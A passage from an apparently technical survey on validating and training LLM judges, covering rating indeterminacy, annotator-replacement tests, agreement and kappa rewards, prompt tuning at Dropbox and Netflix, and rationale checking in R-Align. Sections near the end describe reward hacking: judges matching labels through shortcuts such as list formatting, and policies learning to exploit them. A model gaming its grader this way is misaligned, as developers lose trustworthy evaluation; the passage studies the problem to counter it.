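The ceiling calculation also assumes that each item has one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater may find several ratings reasonable, such as a comment that may be toxic in one context and harmless in another. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater has to pick one option anyway. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters for a response set, which contains every option they consider reasonable.

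*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, contains a model of how views become forced choices:

O = F E θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who have each response set, and E describes mistakes such as lapses of attention. F describes how raters pick one option when they would accept several, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices.

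Suppose 30% of raters think only "toxic" fits a comment, 20% think only "not toxic" fits, and 50% would accept either. If the raters who accept either choose "toxic" one time in five, 40% of all raters choose it and the majority label is "not toxic", even though 80% find "toxic" reasonable. An LLM judge that matches these proportions but usually picks "toxic" when either label fits would return "toxic" and be marked wrong.

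Researchers can't correct this from the forced choices alone, because a comment that 40% of raters consider toxic and 60% consider harmless, with nobody undecided, produces the same data. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, researchers can recover their views from forced choices only if each set of answers a rater might accept has its own option. In this example, it is enough to add a "maybe" option for raters who would accept either answer.

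In their simulations, decisions to allow or suppress an output based on one forced choice per item differed from those of the whole rater population on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than switching to another agreement measure. When raters had a "maybe"-style option for every response set, one rating worked as well as three without that option. Random rater errors mattered less than tie-breaking habits because the errors affect all the candidate judges in much the same way.

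The earlier version also tested five LLM judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings. The dataset's lowest rating category combines "not toxic" and "hard to say", so the data do not show how many of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues called this unknown share β and tried values from 0 to 0.4. They compared the judges by how often each agreed with the human raters about which comments to filter out.

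Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with the majority vote at every value of β. At β = 0 it was the best choice, with 61% of its decisions matching the raters'. But at β = 0.3 it matched only 55% of decisions, while Mistral Small matched 84%, so the chosen judge did about a third worse than the best one (34% in the earlier version of the paper). The published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, reports a largest gap of 31%.

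The toxicity experiment is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because β was an assumption. Mistral Small's match with the raters rose from 6% at β = 0 to 100% at β = 0.4, as would happen if it flagged almost every comment and a higher β counted more comments as toxic. Guerdan and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by the mean squared difference between how often the judge and the raters endorse each option, but this measure also selected Mistral Small at β = 0, where it did far worse than Claude. The larger set of experiments in the published version is better evidence for collecting response sets.

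### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

An accuracy of 68% against the majority vote could be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with what an individual person achieves on the same items. Their test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

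1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who match the judge, and the share who match the person left out. For numerical ratings, use the typical distance from the other scores instead.
2. Calculate ρ_f, the fraction of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_h, the fraction on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
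3. Use a t-test to check whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the results for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Passing the test means that the judge is good enough for its price, so the result depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose a judge and an expert tie on 62 of 100 items, the judge does better on 15 and the expert does better on 23. Then ρ_f is 0.77 and ρ_h is 0.85. Although the expert did better more often, the judge wins this comparison with ε = 0.2 (p = 0.03 before the correction), but not with ε = 0.1 (p = 0.37).

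Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompting method. The exception was MT-bench, where GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator on 77% of the items but beat none of the three experts in the main test. This may be partly because only about two experts had rated each item, so "the remaining annotators" usually meant one person, whose rating is a noisy standard. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features involving colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

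Expert labels were much harder to match than crowd labels. With no examples in the prompt, models passed in 2 of 18 combinations of model and expert-labelled dataset, despite the larger allowance, and in 14 of 22 combinations with crowd-labelled datasets. The comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise because the tasks also differed. For instance, crowd workers rated the sentiment of restaurant reviews, while experts assessed emotional support for queer teenagers. But the results do show that passing against crowd workers is weak evidence that a model would pass on a task that needs experts.

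Calderon and colleagues also prove that an ideal judge under their test would return the majority vote on every item for labels in categories, and the average for numerical scores. This judge does at least as well as every annotator on every item. A developer who optimises a judge for this test is training it to predict the consensus, and a judge that correctly departs from the consensus loses points.

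### Raters who never share the same items

The alternative annotator test needs a fixed group of people who label the same items. Crowd workers often label a few items each, and 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected don't meet the requirement. Their own test, by a team that includes Calderon, Reichart and Dror, repeatedly samples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed ratings with alpha for the human ones. The judge passes if

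α_mixed − α_human + 0.1 × (1 − α_human) > 0

in at least 95% of the samples. The last term lets the judge increase disagreement by up to a tenth.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, for a total of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 71 of these (35%) with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) when each judge's best prompt was counted. The second figure is probably generous, because each judge had up to five attempts. On CIFAR-10H, which has reference labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the crowd workers, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

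Preferences between generated outputs are a harder case. Human alpha was below 0.2 on most of the preference datasets, and on four sets it ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. If human alpha is 0.05, the allowance is 0.095, which is larger than alpha itself. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Below that level, replacing a rater may do no harm, but only because the ratings had so little information in common.

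### The human-likeness score

Han and colleagues ask whether a judge would stand out in a group of human raters. For each of the judges that passed their correlation filter, they average its kappa with each of three annotators and convert the result into a z-score:

z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of humans. The human baseline was 0.801. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, which 23 models achieved, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1, which four did. They suggest that super-consistency could reflect either greater reliability or a tendency to oversimplify.

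A simpler explanation, based on the ceiling calculation, is that these judges may make fewer random errors than a person does. The boundary between human-like and super-consistent judges is also unreliable, because three annotators form only three pairs, which is very little data for estimating a standard deviation, and the human average changes depending on which judge is in the group. GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while Bagel-34B counted as super-consistent with a lower kappa of 0.804.

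The baseline depends on the labelling process as well as the task. The annotators studied model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy on a 350-task pilot before their ratings counted. Less training would probably have lowered their agreement and made it easier for a judge to qualify as human-like.

### Training on the split instead of the majority

Developers who train a judge face the same choice of label. Suppose three of five people prefer answer B to answer A. If the developers keep only the majority vote, a reward model trained on this pair learns the same thing as from a unanimous vote. Its loss, −log σ(d) for a score difference d in favour of B, keeps falling as d grows. If they keep all five votes, the loss is

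−3 log σ(d) − 2 log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, a score difference of about 0.41. The reward model learns to score B slightly higher, and a policy trained on its scores gains less from imitating whatever made B popular. An LLM judge can learn from the split in a similar way if its training targets are the shares of people who chose each option, known as soft labels. Guerdan and colleagues trace soft labels through several earlier studies of classifiers but find that people who validate LLM judges seldom use them.

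Soft labels also preserve minority views that a vote removes. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different opinions. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their replacement test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. When the disagreement matters, they propose testing the judge against each group separately, or failing any judge that makes the ratings noticeably more uniform than human ratings.

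The main drawback of soft labels is that they need many raters. With five votes, a share of 60% has a standard error of 22 points, so a three-to-two split could easily come from a population that is evenly divided or one that favours B by four to one. Soft labels also can't distinguish real differences of opinion from careless ratings or arbitrary choices by undecided raters. Experts who match their own earlier ratings only 82% of the time would produce some splits even if they all held the same views.

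## Training a judge by rewarding matches with human labels

Once developers have a label for each item, they can train a judge to reproduce the labels. They usually train reward models by minimising the average Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), where d is the score of the answer people preferred minus the other answer's score. Minimising this loss maximises the likelihood of the labels.

The reward model agrees with a label whenever d is above zero. At d = 0 the loss is 0.69, and it rises as d becomes negative, so the loss on every disagreement is at least 0.69. A model with a low average loss therefore can't disagree with the labels often. If the average loss is 0.2, the model ranks at most 29% of the pairs (0.2 / 0.69) in the wrong order.

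Developers can't train on the agreement rate directly because a small change in a score almost never changes which answer ranks higher. The rate usually stays the same, which gives no direction for adjusting the model. Developers instead use a loss that changes smoothly with d, the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other. The gradient raises d with a strength of 1 − σ(d), which is 0.88 when the model has the pair wrong by two points, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.12 when the model has the pair right by two points. If a pair is mislabelled and the model is confident about the better answer, the loss produces a large update in the wrong direction.

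A reward model can also have a lower loss than another model but be less accurate. Suppose one model orders nine of ten pairs correctly, but the scores in every pair differ by only 0.1. Its average loss is 0.65. A second model orders eight pairs correctly, with score differences of 3, and two incorrectly, with differences of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.23. Developers would choose the first model if they compared agreement rates and the second if they compared losses.

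### The agreement reward

An LLM judge gives a written verdict, so it has no pair of scores to push apart. Developers instead let it write several judgments of the same item and reward the ones that end in the right verdict. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call this the dominant approach to training LLM judges. The reward is

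R = 1 if the verdict equals the label, and 0 otherwise

Suppose people preferred answer B, and the judge writes eight judgments, of which six choose B and two choose A. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the GRPO advantages are

match: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58

miss: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73

The six matching judgments become more likely and the other two less likely. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage:

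| Matches out of 8 | Advantage of a match | Advantage of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight judgments match the human label, or all eight miss it, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that item. Unanimous matches become more common as training succeeds. If the judge has a 95% chance of matching the label on a pair, all eight judgments match in 66% of groups. If the judge never gives the right verdict on a pair, it has no successful judgment to learn from.

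A wrong label reverses the signs. If the label in the example is A although B is better, the six judgments for B get −0.58 and the two for A get +1.73. Random labelling errors partly cancel out over many items. With 15% of labels wrong at random, the average push towards the better answer is 0.85 − 0.15, or 70% of what it would be with perfect labels, so training is slower but still goes in the right direction. The judge does learn errors that raters share, as they might on the bond question, because those errors don't cancel out.

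The reward also applies to the whole judgment at once. Hong and colleagues distinguish between choosing the criteria for a verdict and applying them carefully. In mathematics the main criterion is obvious, so the judge mostly needs to apply it well. For a chat answer, the verdict can depend on how the judge weighs accuracy, brevity and tone. In 102 judgments they analysed, about 17% of the text named or defined criteria, and the agreement reward gives those words the same credit as the rest. Training on raters' written reasons instead of the agreement reward improved accuracy on subjective categories by 2 to 9 percentage points, while the agreement reward remained competitive on objective ones.

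### J1: an agreement reward without human preferences

A judge can learn from the agreement reward even if no person has compared any of the answers. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 22,000 pairs of answers. All of the preference labels were synthetic. People had written the questions, but the labels came from the way the pairs were made:

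- For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a language model wrote an altered version of the user's request and then answered that version. The label treats this answer as the worse one, because it responds to a different request.
- For 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result.

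This makes labels easy to produce and gives every pair a definite correct verdict. However, a judge could do well on the WildChat pairs mainly by detecting which answer is slightly off topic, while real users often choose between two on-topic answers.

Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore showed the judge each pair in both orders within the same training batch. They also tested a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets the ordinary reward half the time but never the consistency reward.

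The table shows the accuracy of the main pairwise version, trained on both orders with the ordinary reward. On the last two benchmarks, a verdict counts only if it is correct in both orders.

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (votes from Chatbot Arena) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness (answers that can be checked) | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
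| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 |

The 70B model improved by 7 to 17 points on every benchmark except the first, which most directly tests agreement with ordinary users. There it gained 0.4 points on about 10,200 votes, less than the standard error of either figure. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a smaller reward model that outputs only a score and was trained on 237,000 pairs, did better on the same votes (68.3%) but worse on the checkable answers (66.7%). The synthetic labels seem to have made J1 much better at recognising correct answers and noticing when a response ignored instructions, but to have hardly improved the 70B model's ability to predict what people like.

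Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to decide which version of each model to keep, so the RewardBench scores may be slightly inflated. Much of the models' improvement also comes from the training data. EvalPlanner-70B, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with a method that doesn't generate new judgments during training, scored 70.2% on PPE Correctness and 93.8% on RewardBench.

Showing the judge both answer orders did little by itself to improve consistency. On PPE Correctness, the original 8B model changed its verdict on 44% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Training reduced this to 37%, whether the judge saw one random order or both, and training with the consistency reward reduced it to 29%. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, while its accuracy in a single order fell by less than one point.

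Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version of the judge, which scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. The training data contained no scores, so the judge scored the two answers in each pair separately and received a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. The 8B version judged 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs correctly, 10 points more than the pairwise judge got right in both orders. It gave equal scores to the two answers in 9.4% of pairs.

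Ties can be a bigger problem on other data. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the 70B pointwise judge picked the preferred answer only 50.6% of the time when it scored each answer once. Averaging 32 sampled scores per answer raised this to 65.1%, probably largely because averages rarely tie. The reward depends only on which score is higher, so it doesn't teach the judge what a score of 7 should mean.

In another of the team's tests, a version with an added penalty for wrong verdicts scored 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, compared with 48.3% without the penalty, and 44.9% on JudgeBench, compared with 42.0%. But GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Unless many judgments had no readable verdict, the two versions had practically the same training signal. Differences of a few points on these small benchmarks (205 and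 350 pairs) may therefore be chance.

### Rewards for numerical scores

If the judge gives a score instead of a choice, an exact-match reward treats a near miss like a bad one. Squared error gives partial credit:

R = −(judge's score − human score)²

Suppose the human score is 5 and the judge's four sampled scores are 5, 4, 4 and 2. The two rewards lead to different advantages:

| Sampled score | Exact-match advantage | Squared-error reward | Squared-error advantage |
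|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.73 | 0 | +0.76 |
| 4 | −0.58 | −1 | +0.48 |
| 4 | −0.58 | −1 | +0.48 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −9 | −1.72 |

With squared error, the bad miss gives the two near misses positive advantages. Once the judge stops giving scores as low as 2, the near misses become the worst scores in the group and their advantages turn negative.

The choice of reward also determines which score the judge learns to give when raters disagree. Suppose three raters give an answer a 5 and two give it a 1, and the judge trains on all five ratings. An exact-match reward is highest, on average, when the judge gives the most common rating, 5. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 3.4, so the best whole-number score is 3, which no rater gave. Absolute error is lowest at the median, which is also 5.

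Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Score Prediction*, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to grade school essays, using a reward based on absolute error divided by the length of the scale. Their test data came from ASAP, a set of 12,978 English essays on eight assignments, with scales ranging from 0–3 to 0–60. When only the score was rewarded, the model reached an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.802, compared with 0.784 for a model the team trained with ordinary supervised learning. During this training, agreement kept rising, but the feedback the model wrote before giving the score got worse.

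### Kappa as a reward in essay scoring

Researchers in automated essay scoring were rewarding models for agreement with human scores in 2018, before LLM judges existed. Their standard measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, so they tried to use it as the reward. But kappa is calculated over a set of essays, while reinforcement learning requires a reward for each one.

With a single essay, both raters' variances are zero, so kappa is 0 for any miss, however large, and undefined for a match. With a batch of essays, kappa is a single number, so every essay gets the same reward whether the model scored it well or badly. Kappa also depends on which essays are in the batch. If people gave four essays a 4 each, and the model gave them 4, 4, 4 and 5, kappa is zero despite three exact matches and a near miss, because the human scores don't vary.

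In 2018, Wang and colleagues calculated a reward for each essay by placing it in several randomly chosen packs and averaging the packs' kappas. An essay that the model scores inaccurately lowers the kappa of every pack it is in, which lowers its reward. The method needs many calculations per essay, and the reward depends partly on which other essays are in the pack. Their model also had to choose among separate score categories, and it did poorly on assignments with many possible scores.

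Do, Ryu and Lee (2024), in *Autoregressive Multi-trait Essay Scoring via Reinforcement Learning with Scoring-aware Multiple Rewards*, replaced the random packs with two kappas. Their model scores several traits of each essay, such as content, organisation and word choice. The batch-wise kappa compares the model with people across the essays in a batch, as before. The trait-wise kappa compares them across the traits of one essay, so each essay gets its own reward. The combined reward is the average of the two. Do and colleagues added a second reward based on the root of the mean squared error, and then tested which parts mattered:

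| Reward | Average kappa on ASAP traits |
|---|---|
| None (supervised learning only) | 0.695 |
| Both kappas, no error reward | 0.691 |
| Error only | 0.696 |
| Error and batch-wise kappa | 0.695 |
| Error and trait-wise kappa | 0.698 |
| Error and both kappas | 0.699 |

Rewarding kappa alone lowered kappa slightly. The training procedure also adjusted the weights of the two rewards, shifting weight from kappa to error as training went on. All the differences are small compared with the variation of about 0.02 between test folds, although Do and colleagues report that the full system's improvement is statistically significant. When people give every trait of an essay the same score, the trait-wise kappa drops to zero after a single near miss, just as in the batch of four essays.

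*A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates kappa over a sliding window of the model's 64 most recent outputs. This gives a steadier estimate than a small batch, but each score is only one of 64, so a good score and a bad one produce similar rewards. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges these small differences along with any noise from the changing window. The paper also uses a trait-wise kappa, a squared-error reward and a reward for feedback that resembles a stronger model's.

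Kappa for the overall score on a set of Chinese primary school essays was 0.612 with a window of 16, 0.641 with 32, 0.656 with 64 and 0.659 with 128. Larger windows appear to help up to about 64, but the evidence is weak because the test set has only about 95 essays and each figure comes from a single training run.

The reward also accounts for only part of the reported gain in agreement. Kappa was 0.528 after supervised learning, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.579. It reached 0.656 in the finished system, which also receives a rough score from a second model before it grades an essay.

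Vaughn and Justice's analysis helps explain why a simple error reward does nearly as well as kappa. Both measures depend mainly on the squared difference between the model's scores and the human ones, and they differ mainly in how widely the model must spread its scores to do well. A model that minimises squared error keeps uncertain scores near the average. Vaughn and Justice prove that, for a linear model, the scores that maximise kappa are the scores that minimise squared error, stretched away from the average until they vary as much as the human ones.

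If the model's scores correlate at 0.7 with the human scores, stretching them raises kappa from 0.66 to 0.70, but it also raises the mean squared error from 51% to 60% of the variance of the human scores. The individual scores become less accurate, so the gain in kappa is worthwhile only if the spread of the grades matters for its own sake.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of training the model

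Many companies can't train their judge. Jang and Silavong (2025), of J.P. Morgan, point out that firms often have too few labelled examples from their own business and can't change the weights of closed models. These firms can still optimise agreement by changing the judge's instructions. In the automated version, the judge grades a labelled set, a second language model reads the judge's mistakes and rewrites the instructions, and the developers keep the instructions that produce the most agreement with people.

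*How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox used this method for a judge that rates a document's relevance to a search query from 1 to 5. Dropbox wanted to switch from OpenAI's o3 to a cheaper open model, but the prompt it had tuned for o3 worked less well on the new model. A model rewrote the prompt using the size and direction of each error, the human rater's explanation and the judge's own reasoning. The new prompt cut the error from 8.83 to 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 100. If 100 represents the largest possible squared difference between the judge's rating and the human's, the typical difference fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9.

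In a second Dropbox experiment, with a much smaller model, the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26. Of the model's 856 original responses, 358 were in a broken format and counted as completely wrong, compared with 9 under the new prompt. If each of those counted as 100, the broken responses account for about 42 of the original 46.88 points, and the average error of the readable responses rose from about 9 to about 16. The new prompt may have improved the model's formatting without bringing its ratings any closer to people's.

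#### Overfitting to a small labelled set

Prompt tuning usually relies on few labels. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises that 30 labels from a domain expert are far better than 300 from non-experts. The expert's labels may be of higher quality, but 30 are too few for choosing among many prompts. Suppose a developer compares ten prompts that would each agree with people 85% of the time in the long run, and that their errors are independent. On average, the best of the ten will score about 94% on 30 items, about 90% on 100 items and about 87% on 1,000 items. The winner is no better than the others, so it will average 85% on new items. The effect is smaller in practice because real prompts for the same model share many of their errors, though it grows as the developer compares more prompts.

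A language model that rewrites prompts can also memorise the examples. In Dropbox's early experiments, it copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the labelled documents into the prompt, which improved the ratings of those documents but not of others. Some rewritten prompts also changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon added rules against both. They restricted the optimiser further for the judge that was already in use. People wrote down what the judge had misunderstood, the team turned each explanation into a one-line rule, and the optimiser could only choose which rules to include. One such rule takes at least a point off documents more than a year old unless they are clearly still useful.

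Netflix holds back part of its data to detect overfitting when it tunes LLM judges. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short texts telling members why a film or series might suit them. Netflix tuned a separate judge for each of three criteria, using about 900 explanations that people had marked as pass or fail, with a written reason for every fail. The model that rewrites the rubric receives mistakes from the training portion only. Netflix uses a validation portion to choose which version of the rubric to keep, and a separate test portion to measure the improvement. Kong and colleagues repeated the procedure eight times with different splits so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky split.

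The validation score gives three times as much weight to the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects as to the share of good ones that it passes. Netflix can rewrite or drop a good explanation that the judge wrongly rejects, but it can't take back a bad one that members have already read.

Tuning on pass and fail labels alone worked badly for one of the three criteria. Every rewrite made the judge catch fewer bad explanations, so the validation step rejected them all and returned nearly the original rubric. The rewriting model can tell from a label that a verdict was wrong but not why, so it has to guess at a rule. When the model also received the cases where the judge and the rater had failed an explanation for different reasons, the tuned rubric did better than the original on the test data. On a second criterion, the judge already agreed so closely with the human labels under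 the original rubric that neither method made a difference.

All three portions of the split come from the same collection of examples, so even a careful split can't show whether the judge will keep agreeing with people as the catalogue changes. Netflix therefore had people rate about 300 new explanations in each week of its trials. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a summary of the company's blog post of 14 October 2026, at least three people rate each explanation and the majority decides. The judge's agreement with that majority has to stay within two standard deviations of the average rater's. If it falls below that range, Netflix tunes the rubric again with the new labels added, and a person has to approve the changes before the judge uses them.

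## Judges that match the label for the wrong reason

An agreement reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge gets the same reward for sound reasoning as for relying on a shortcut such as length or formatting. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. Answer A sympathises and gives three pieces of advice in a bulleted list. Answer B explains that anxiety about public speaking involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A judge might prefer A because a bulleted list is easier to scan than a dense paragraph, or because A acknowledges the user's feelings while B is clinical and insensitive. If the human label is A, the judge gets a reward of 1 in both cases.

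More labels of the same kind don't solve the problem. A judge's average agreement reward is the probability that it gives the correct verdict. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that two judges with the same probability get the same reward even if their reasoning has nothing in common.

The reason a judge agrees with people matters once a policy trains on its verdicts. Suppose exactly one answer in each labelled pair contains a list, and people prefer that answer 75% of the time, usually for other reasons. A judge that always picks the list agrees with people on 75% of pairs, and so does a judge that assesses content but gets a quarter of the pairs wrong. A policy trained on the list-picking judge will learn to put a list in every answer. The judge can then no longer use lists to choose between answers, and its agreement with people falls to 50%.

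### Checking the rationale as well as the verdict

Lai and colleagues attached a reference rationale to every pair in three benchmarks. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, then picked out the decisive points in each reference and checked whether the judge's rationale contained them. A rationale fails if it criticises an answer's tone when the reference points to a calculation error, or if it only remarks that one answer is more detailed. The results go into three measures:

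label accuracy = correct verdicts / all pairs

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose rationale fails / correct verdicts

fidelity score = correct verdicts whose rationale passes / all pairs

Fidelity therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). The table compares RRM-32B, a judge trained to reason before giving a verdict, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model less than half its size. HelpSteer3 is a set of expert preferences with written comments.

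| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

Accuracy gives no basis for choosing between these two judges. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each of them, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on other benchmarks kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the judge but collapsed when RRM-32B was.

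### Training on verdicts alone, and on both

Lai and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges, using two different rewards. One was the ordinary agreement reward. The other, which they call R-Align, also requires a sound rationale:

R = 1 if the verdict equals the label and the rationale passes the check, and 0 otherwise

The judge can learn from this reward even when all its verdicts are correct. Suppose it writes eight judgments of a pair, all with the right verdict, and three of the rationales pass. Under GRPO, the agreement reward would give all eight an advantage of zero. The stricter reward would give +1.29 to the three whose rationales pass and −0.77 to the other five. Lai and colleagues used PPO, but the reward distinguishes the judgments in the same way. Querying Gemini-3-Pro about every training judgment would be too expensive, so they used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B,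 to check the rationales.

Each judge then provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The judge compared the policy's answer with one from another model, and the policy received +1 if its answer won and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the other model's also received −1, which limited the policy's ability to win through length, whichever judge was used. The first three columns of figures below are for HelpSteer3, and the last is the policy's average score on eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

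| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no judge training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, agreement reward | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no judge training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, agreement reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

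The agreement reward made the 14B judge slightly more accurate, but its spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on all three benchmarks. The 8B judge's spurious correctness changed by about two points at most, so training on verdicts alone doesn't always damage the rationales.

R-Align produced the better policy at both sizes. With the 14B judges, the policy averaged 61.7 overall with R-Align and 59.4 with the agreement reward, but training raised its chat scores and lowered its scores on tasks with checkable answers. On the three benchmarks of general chat ability, which other LLM judges grade, the average rose from 47.4 before training to 65.2 with the agreement reward and 69.5 with R-Align. On the five benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, it fell from 57.8 to 55.8 with the agreement reward and 57.0 with R-Align. R-Align therefore reduced the harm to checkable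 skills, but the policy's overall improvement came entirely from the chat benchmarks, which are graded by LLMs.

### How far the correlations can be trusted

Across the judges they tested, Lai and colleagues found that accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only 0.366 with the policy average, while fidelity correlated 0.947. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.382 and 0.220 for accuracy, and 0.924 and 0.963 for fidelity.

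These correlations appear to come from seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.81 for accuracy (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.98) and 0.90 for fidelity (0.31 to 0.99). These intervals are too wide to tell which measure is the better predictor. RRM-32B is an example of an accurate judge that trained a bad policy, but one example isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

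In two of the table's comparisons, fidelity and policy performance moved in opposite directions. The agreement reward lowered the 14B judge's fidelity by 4.4 points, but its policy did slightly better. It raised the 8B judge's fidelity by 0.9 points, but its policy did slightly worse. These policy differences of 0.3 and 0.5 points could easily be noise, but the same caution applies to the larger gains from R-Align, since Lai and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

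### Who decides which reasons are right

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales and graded the judges against them. It also had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested (5.6% on HelpSteer3 and 1.6% on PPE Preference), probably partly because its reasoning was compared with rationales in its own style.

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references for RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference. It was given the human label first and told to explain why the preferred answer was better. If it found no important difference, it had to explain how tone, brevity or formatting supported the label. References written this way justify the label even if the rater chose badly. The HelpSteer3 references have a firmer basis because they combine comments from human reviewers.

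To check the grading, people assessed only 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales on HelpSteer3, and Gemini-3-Pro's decisions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.90. If 60% of the rationales were sound, as Gemini-3-Pro's grades suggest, a checker that approved all of them would score 0.75.

There may also be several good reasons for the same preference. In the presentation example, a judge could reasonably prefer answer A for its practical advice, but it would fail the check if the reference mentioned only empathy. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that it is small in practice because strong models from different companies seldom fail. GPT-5 with reasoning had a spurious correctness of 11.7% on HelpSteer3, and Gemini-2.5-Pro had 12.4%. Strong models may find the same reasons as the reference, but they may also mention more points, so they are more likely to include the decisive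 one.

Sun and colleagues score rationales without using reference rationales. Their system breaks a rationale into separate claims and scores it on whether the evidence supports the claims, whether they cover the important differences between the answers, and whether they justify the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.55, while their average is 0.67.

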